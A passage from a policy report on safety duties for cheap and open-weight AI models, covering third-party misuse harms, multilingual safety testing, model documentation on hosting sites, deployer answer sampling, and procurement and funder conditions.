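So far the example has counted harm to a model's users and the victims of a disaster, but not smaller harms to people when someone else uses a cheap model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency gave no breakdown, so it isn't clear how many attacks relied on open models and how many on illicit access to closed ones.

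A hospital can be a victim of such an attack even if none of its staff use AI. Victims of sexual deepfakes may not use AI either. The UN panel cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries. A company that measured exposure by counting its users would miss these victims and find nothing especially vulnerable about the people doing the harm.

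More harm from a model is a reason to spend more on its safety only if the spending would reduce that harm. Suppose misuse of the cheap model in the example does as much harm to third parties each year as 10 million bad answers. If the safety budget could halve that harm as well, the frontier model would be the better choice only if *p* exceeded 0.39 percent, instead of 0.29 percent. But if the cheap model is open-weight, its developer can do almost nothing to limit misuse, so the extra spending might prevent very little of this harm and the threshold would stay close to 0.29 percent.

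Capability also matters, because a cheap model is useful to criminals only if it is fairly good at hacking. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation. Since the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, tests of today's frontier models give some warning of what attackers will be able to do cheaply next year.

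Spending on the victims' defences may protect them better than spending on either model. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good security practices would have prevented nearly all of them. A small clinic with no technical staff may need help to follow those practices, and retraining a model that attackers have already downloaded would not provide that help.

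## What duties have been proposed for cheap and open models, and who would carry them?

Recent calls for mandatory AI testing have mostly concerned frontier models. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Nearly all the measures proposed for cheaper models are voluntary. They also involve more people, because the developer of a cheap or open model often has no contact with its users.

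Three imaginary cases show where these proposals work and where they fail. A large foreign company offers a free chatbot in a country where it has no office. A ministry of health downloads an open-weight model and uses it to answer patients' questions. A local start-up with five programmers and no safety staff trains a small model to advise farmers.

### Developers

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies promised to test their models in multiple languages and to produce evidence about AI's effects on jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. These two promises are called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported that smaller Indian developers such as Sarvam and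 Soket joined the frontier companies.

Nobody can enforce these promises. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language commitment but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let outsiders run tests without fear of legal threats. A binding international version looks unlikely for now. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the United States may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global governance of AI.

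Which models a company tests matters a lot to users of cheap models. The gap between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was much wider in Swahili than in English, so results for the larger one alone would have hidden much of the smaller one's weakness. Publishing results for every tier would take large companies little extra work, because they already run most of the tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish many of the results. A legislature could require this by extending the release reports that California requires for frontier models to every model with more than, say, a million users. Unlike a fine, a published result also helps people in other countries, including those whose governments have no power over the company.

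Testing in more languages costs more, but national AI safety institutes have already done some of the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. One model responded acceptably 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

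That difference would matter a great deal to the health ministry, but the institutes did not say which model got which score. They were mainly trying to improve testing methods, and they ran each test only once in most languages. They published the prompts and the testing software, which anyone can reuse.

Reusing prompts keeps the work manageable even for the start-up. If judging an answer takes three minutes, having two reviewers check each of a model's 699 answers would take 70 hours in total. Translating the prompts at five minutes each would add 58 hours, but only for the first team to use a language. Swahili was the only African language in the exercise, so a start-up working in Hausa would still have to pay for the translation or find someone who will.

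A developer can't safely skip testing in a language just because other models do well in it. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reports tests of 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, 22 of which were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the reverse of the usual pattern. The study also used results from some languages to predict failures in a language it had left out. Given one request that defeated a model's safeguards and one that didn't, the method ranked the pair correctly 87.5 percent of the time. That is too unreliable to replace a test, but it could save money by helping a developer decide what reviewers should check first.

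Small models also need regular updates. Companies announce retirement dates for old models, but deployers also need to know whether anyone will fix faults before then. A developer could promise to bring safety improvements to its cheapest model within six months of its flagship, which would have roughly halved the year-long wait for Haiku 5.5. The developer would have to retrain the small model more often, and deployers would have to adapt their services to each new version. Forcing deployers to switch immediately could take a charity's advice line offline, so the old version should stay available long enough for them to test the new one. For open models, a developer can only publish a corrected version and mark the old one as outdated.

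Li and colleagues want developers to monitor the share of safety examples in the training data for distillation. It would be better to require developers to test the student model before and after distillation than to fix that share by rule, because safety examples sometimes make small models less safe. Developers could then choose the training data themselves.

The usual objection to all these duties is that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford them. Scaling the duties with users or revenue addresses most of that objection. The foreign company would have to test its free chatbot in every language with many users, while the start-up would test in one. But a rule based on user numbers would leave out languages with few users, so someone other than the developer may need to pay for testing in them.

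### Sites that host models

Sites such as Hugging Face could require safety documentation before they let people share a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had some safety information. But developers often gave only general warnings and did not explain what they had tested or how the model had failed. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

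Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record which models a new one is based on, whether other models' outputs shaped its training, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. They also suggest software that would keep this history attached to a model whenever someone retrains and shares it. The ministry could then see that a Swahili model came from Llama, that someone had compressed it to 4 bits, and that nobody had tested it since.

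A hosting site could enforce this without going to court. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, give well-documented models a badge or more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They also want licences that prohibit harmful uses, because 61 percent of the models have permissive licences, which leave little room for such restrictions. New licences might discourage some misuse, but they wouldn't improve the medical advice from the ministry's model.

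Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that, like many privacy notices, it burdens its writers and seldom helps readers. Chae and colleagues reply that people who download models have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. Most programmers do, but a small ministry's only IT officer may not know what a benchmark score means. A short list of the languages and uses that nobody has tested might help that officer more than a long table of results. Developers also have an incentive to leave out bad results, so Chae and colleagues recommend outside audits and checks by the hosting site.

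Strict rules could prevent some open releases. A student who had to pay for tests in ten languages would probably keep the model private or upload it to a site with no rules. Hosting sites can avoid this by accepting "not tested" and saving stricter requirements for models with many downloads or dangerous capabilities. A start-up could then share its model without hiring safety staff, and potential users would know what still needed checking.

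None of this changes a copy that someone has already downloaded. A site could warn registered users when it learns of a fault, but the warning wouldn't reach people who got the file from a colleague. Hosting rules don't apply to the foreign company's chatbot, because its weights are closed.

### Deployers

A deployer knows what its service is for and can test it with the people who will use it. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with community health workers when developing Samiksha, a set of tests for India. The workers explained which words people use and how long they want answers to be, according to Bhatia and colleagues. An English health test translated into an Indian language might miss common questions about tuberculosis, because the disease is much rarer in the countries where most tests are made.

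Local reviewers also catch mistakes that automated judges miss. In the joint exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Most often, the model gave harmful information after a warning, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Suppose that doctors working for the ministry check a random sample of *n* answers and find none of them dangerous. If the true share of dangerous answers is *r*, the chance of such a clean sample is

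(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. If none of 300 sampled answers is dangerous, the ministry therefore has good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of answers to similar questions are dangerous. Checking 300 answers at three minutes each takes 15 hours.

The same check would be far too small for a chatbot that gives 500 million answers a year, because 1 percent of those would be 5 million dangerous answers. A duty that grew with the number of users could require the company to check 30,000 answers. If none of them were dangerous, the limit would fall to 0.01 percent. The work would take 1,500 hours, a little less than a year for one reviewer. The start-up could check 300 answers from a trial with a few hundred farmers before offering its service more widely. If reviewers found dangerous answers, either organisation would have to fix them and draw a new sample.

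The start-up could also add a free guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to reduce its need for safety staff. But a guard model screens for harmful content, so it probably wouldn't flag advice that gave the wrong dose of a pesticide.

Enforcement is weakest when the deployer is the government. If the ministry skips the test, only a national auditor, a parliament or a donor is likely to object. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that government guidelines for generative AI are rare in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so the ministry's staff may have no rules to follow. The start-up has even less reason to test unless a customer asks for the results.

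### Governments and development banks as buyers

Buyers can enforce a test without a new law or regulator, by refusing to pay for a service that fails it. In the same report, the World Bank advises governments to use their buying power to test and evaluate AI before they expand its use in public services. Governments already buy a fair amount of AI. The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) lists 17,865 AI contracts, found among 6.1 million public contracts from several databases.

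The World Bank could also set conditions for the projects it finances. Its *Procurement Regulations* (2025) bind borrowers and include "fit for purpose" among their principles. Its *Procurement for Borrowers* tells borrowers to judge bids for international contracts partly on quality, with weights that reflect risk. A borrower could use this rule to give credit for good test results in Swahili.

The Bank could go further and make such tests compulsory, as it has with other requirements. In July 2025 the World Bank (2025) announced that companies would have to include local labour in civil works contracts on projects it funds. Its brief on small AI refers to "responsible AI adoption" but names no safety test that a product must pass.

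A useful contract would require tests of the exact version on offer, including any compression, in the languages that patients or farmers speak. It would also require new tests after each major update and let the buyer cancel if the results got much worse. Such terms could favour large suppliers, who have staff to produce the paperwork. To avoid this, the buyer could pay for the tests and run the same ones on every shortlisted product. A start-up with a good Hausa model might then win the contract over a famous company, even if the start-up had never written a system card.

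Purchasing rules don't help here because the foreign company's chatbot is free and the ministry downloaded its model without signing a contract. If the ministry runs the model as part of a project financed by the World Bank, the Bank could make testing a condition of the loan. Otherwise, the same tests would happen only if the ministry chose to adopt them.

### Funders

In September 2026, 60 organisations committed to helping an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own languages within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and the World Bank Group among the signatories, alongside African groups such as Masakhane and Sunbird. The signatories plan to develop open language data, benchmarks and tools that any developer can use. The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's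 *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, also calls for making sure developers use the benchmarks.

Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track what each signatory does. The signatories are still deciding how to govern the coalition. The Gates Foundation has separately committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, which gives it some influence over the projects it funds but little over Google.

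The commitment's section on safety covers privacy, consent and control of data. It does not mention whether models refuse harmful requests or give dangerous advice, although the new benchmarks could measure both. If a benchmark measured only fluency, a model could score highly while giving the wrong dose of a medicine in fluent Hausa. Before the details are settled, funders could require every language benchmark they pay for to include some questions on health, money and self-harm, and to use reviewers who speak the language.

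The computing for such work can be cheap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 African projects that evaluated AI. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, did one study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost around $60 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A South African team used its own hardware and some rented computing to study how well models detect sentiment. It had no outside funding, but it depended on volunteers to label the data.

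Keeping the work going is harder, because all 12 projects relied on temporary resources, such as research grants or free credits from AI companies. One had to combine credits from five sources. Researchers can't monitor a model through several updates if the money runs out after the first test, so Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year funding and dedicated computing. They also note that a researcher who depends on a company's free credits may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

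Money alone wouldn't give local testers control. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing, but published records don't show it running any models. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues want every participating institute to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and Canada didn't run any models either, so a lack of money isn't the only explanation. Still, an institute that can rerun a Swahili test next year would be more useful to a ministry in Nairobi than one that helped with a single test abroad.

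### Duties that are useful on either view of proportionality

People who want safety effort to depend on a model's capability may see little point in testing a weak farming model extensively, while those who want it to depend on exposure may not care much about hacking tests for a model that few people use. But both have reason to support published results for every tier. Even someone concerned only with catastrophes should want to know when a cheap model, like Haiku 5.5, becomes capable enough to need weapons safeguards. A deployer could learn from the same report how often the model gives wrong answers in Hausa.

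Both should also want hosting sites to record where each modified copy came from and what its makers changed. These records would help a security researcher find versions of a powerful model that no longer refuse harmful requests, and help a clinic avoid a version that nobody has tested.

Shared tests in many languages are also useful on both views. In the joint exercise, models were worst at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, especially outside English. This puts ordinary users at risk and weakens protection against the most serious misuse, since people who want to cause harm don't all write in English. Shared tests are also the only one of these duties that would help much with a model the ministry downloaded two years ago. Its staff could test their own copy without the developer's permission and replace it if the results were poor.
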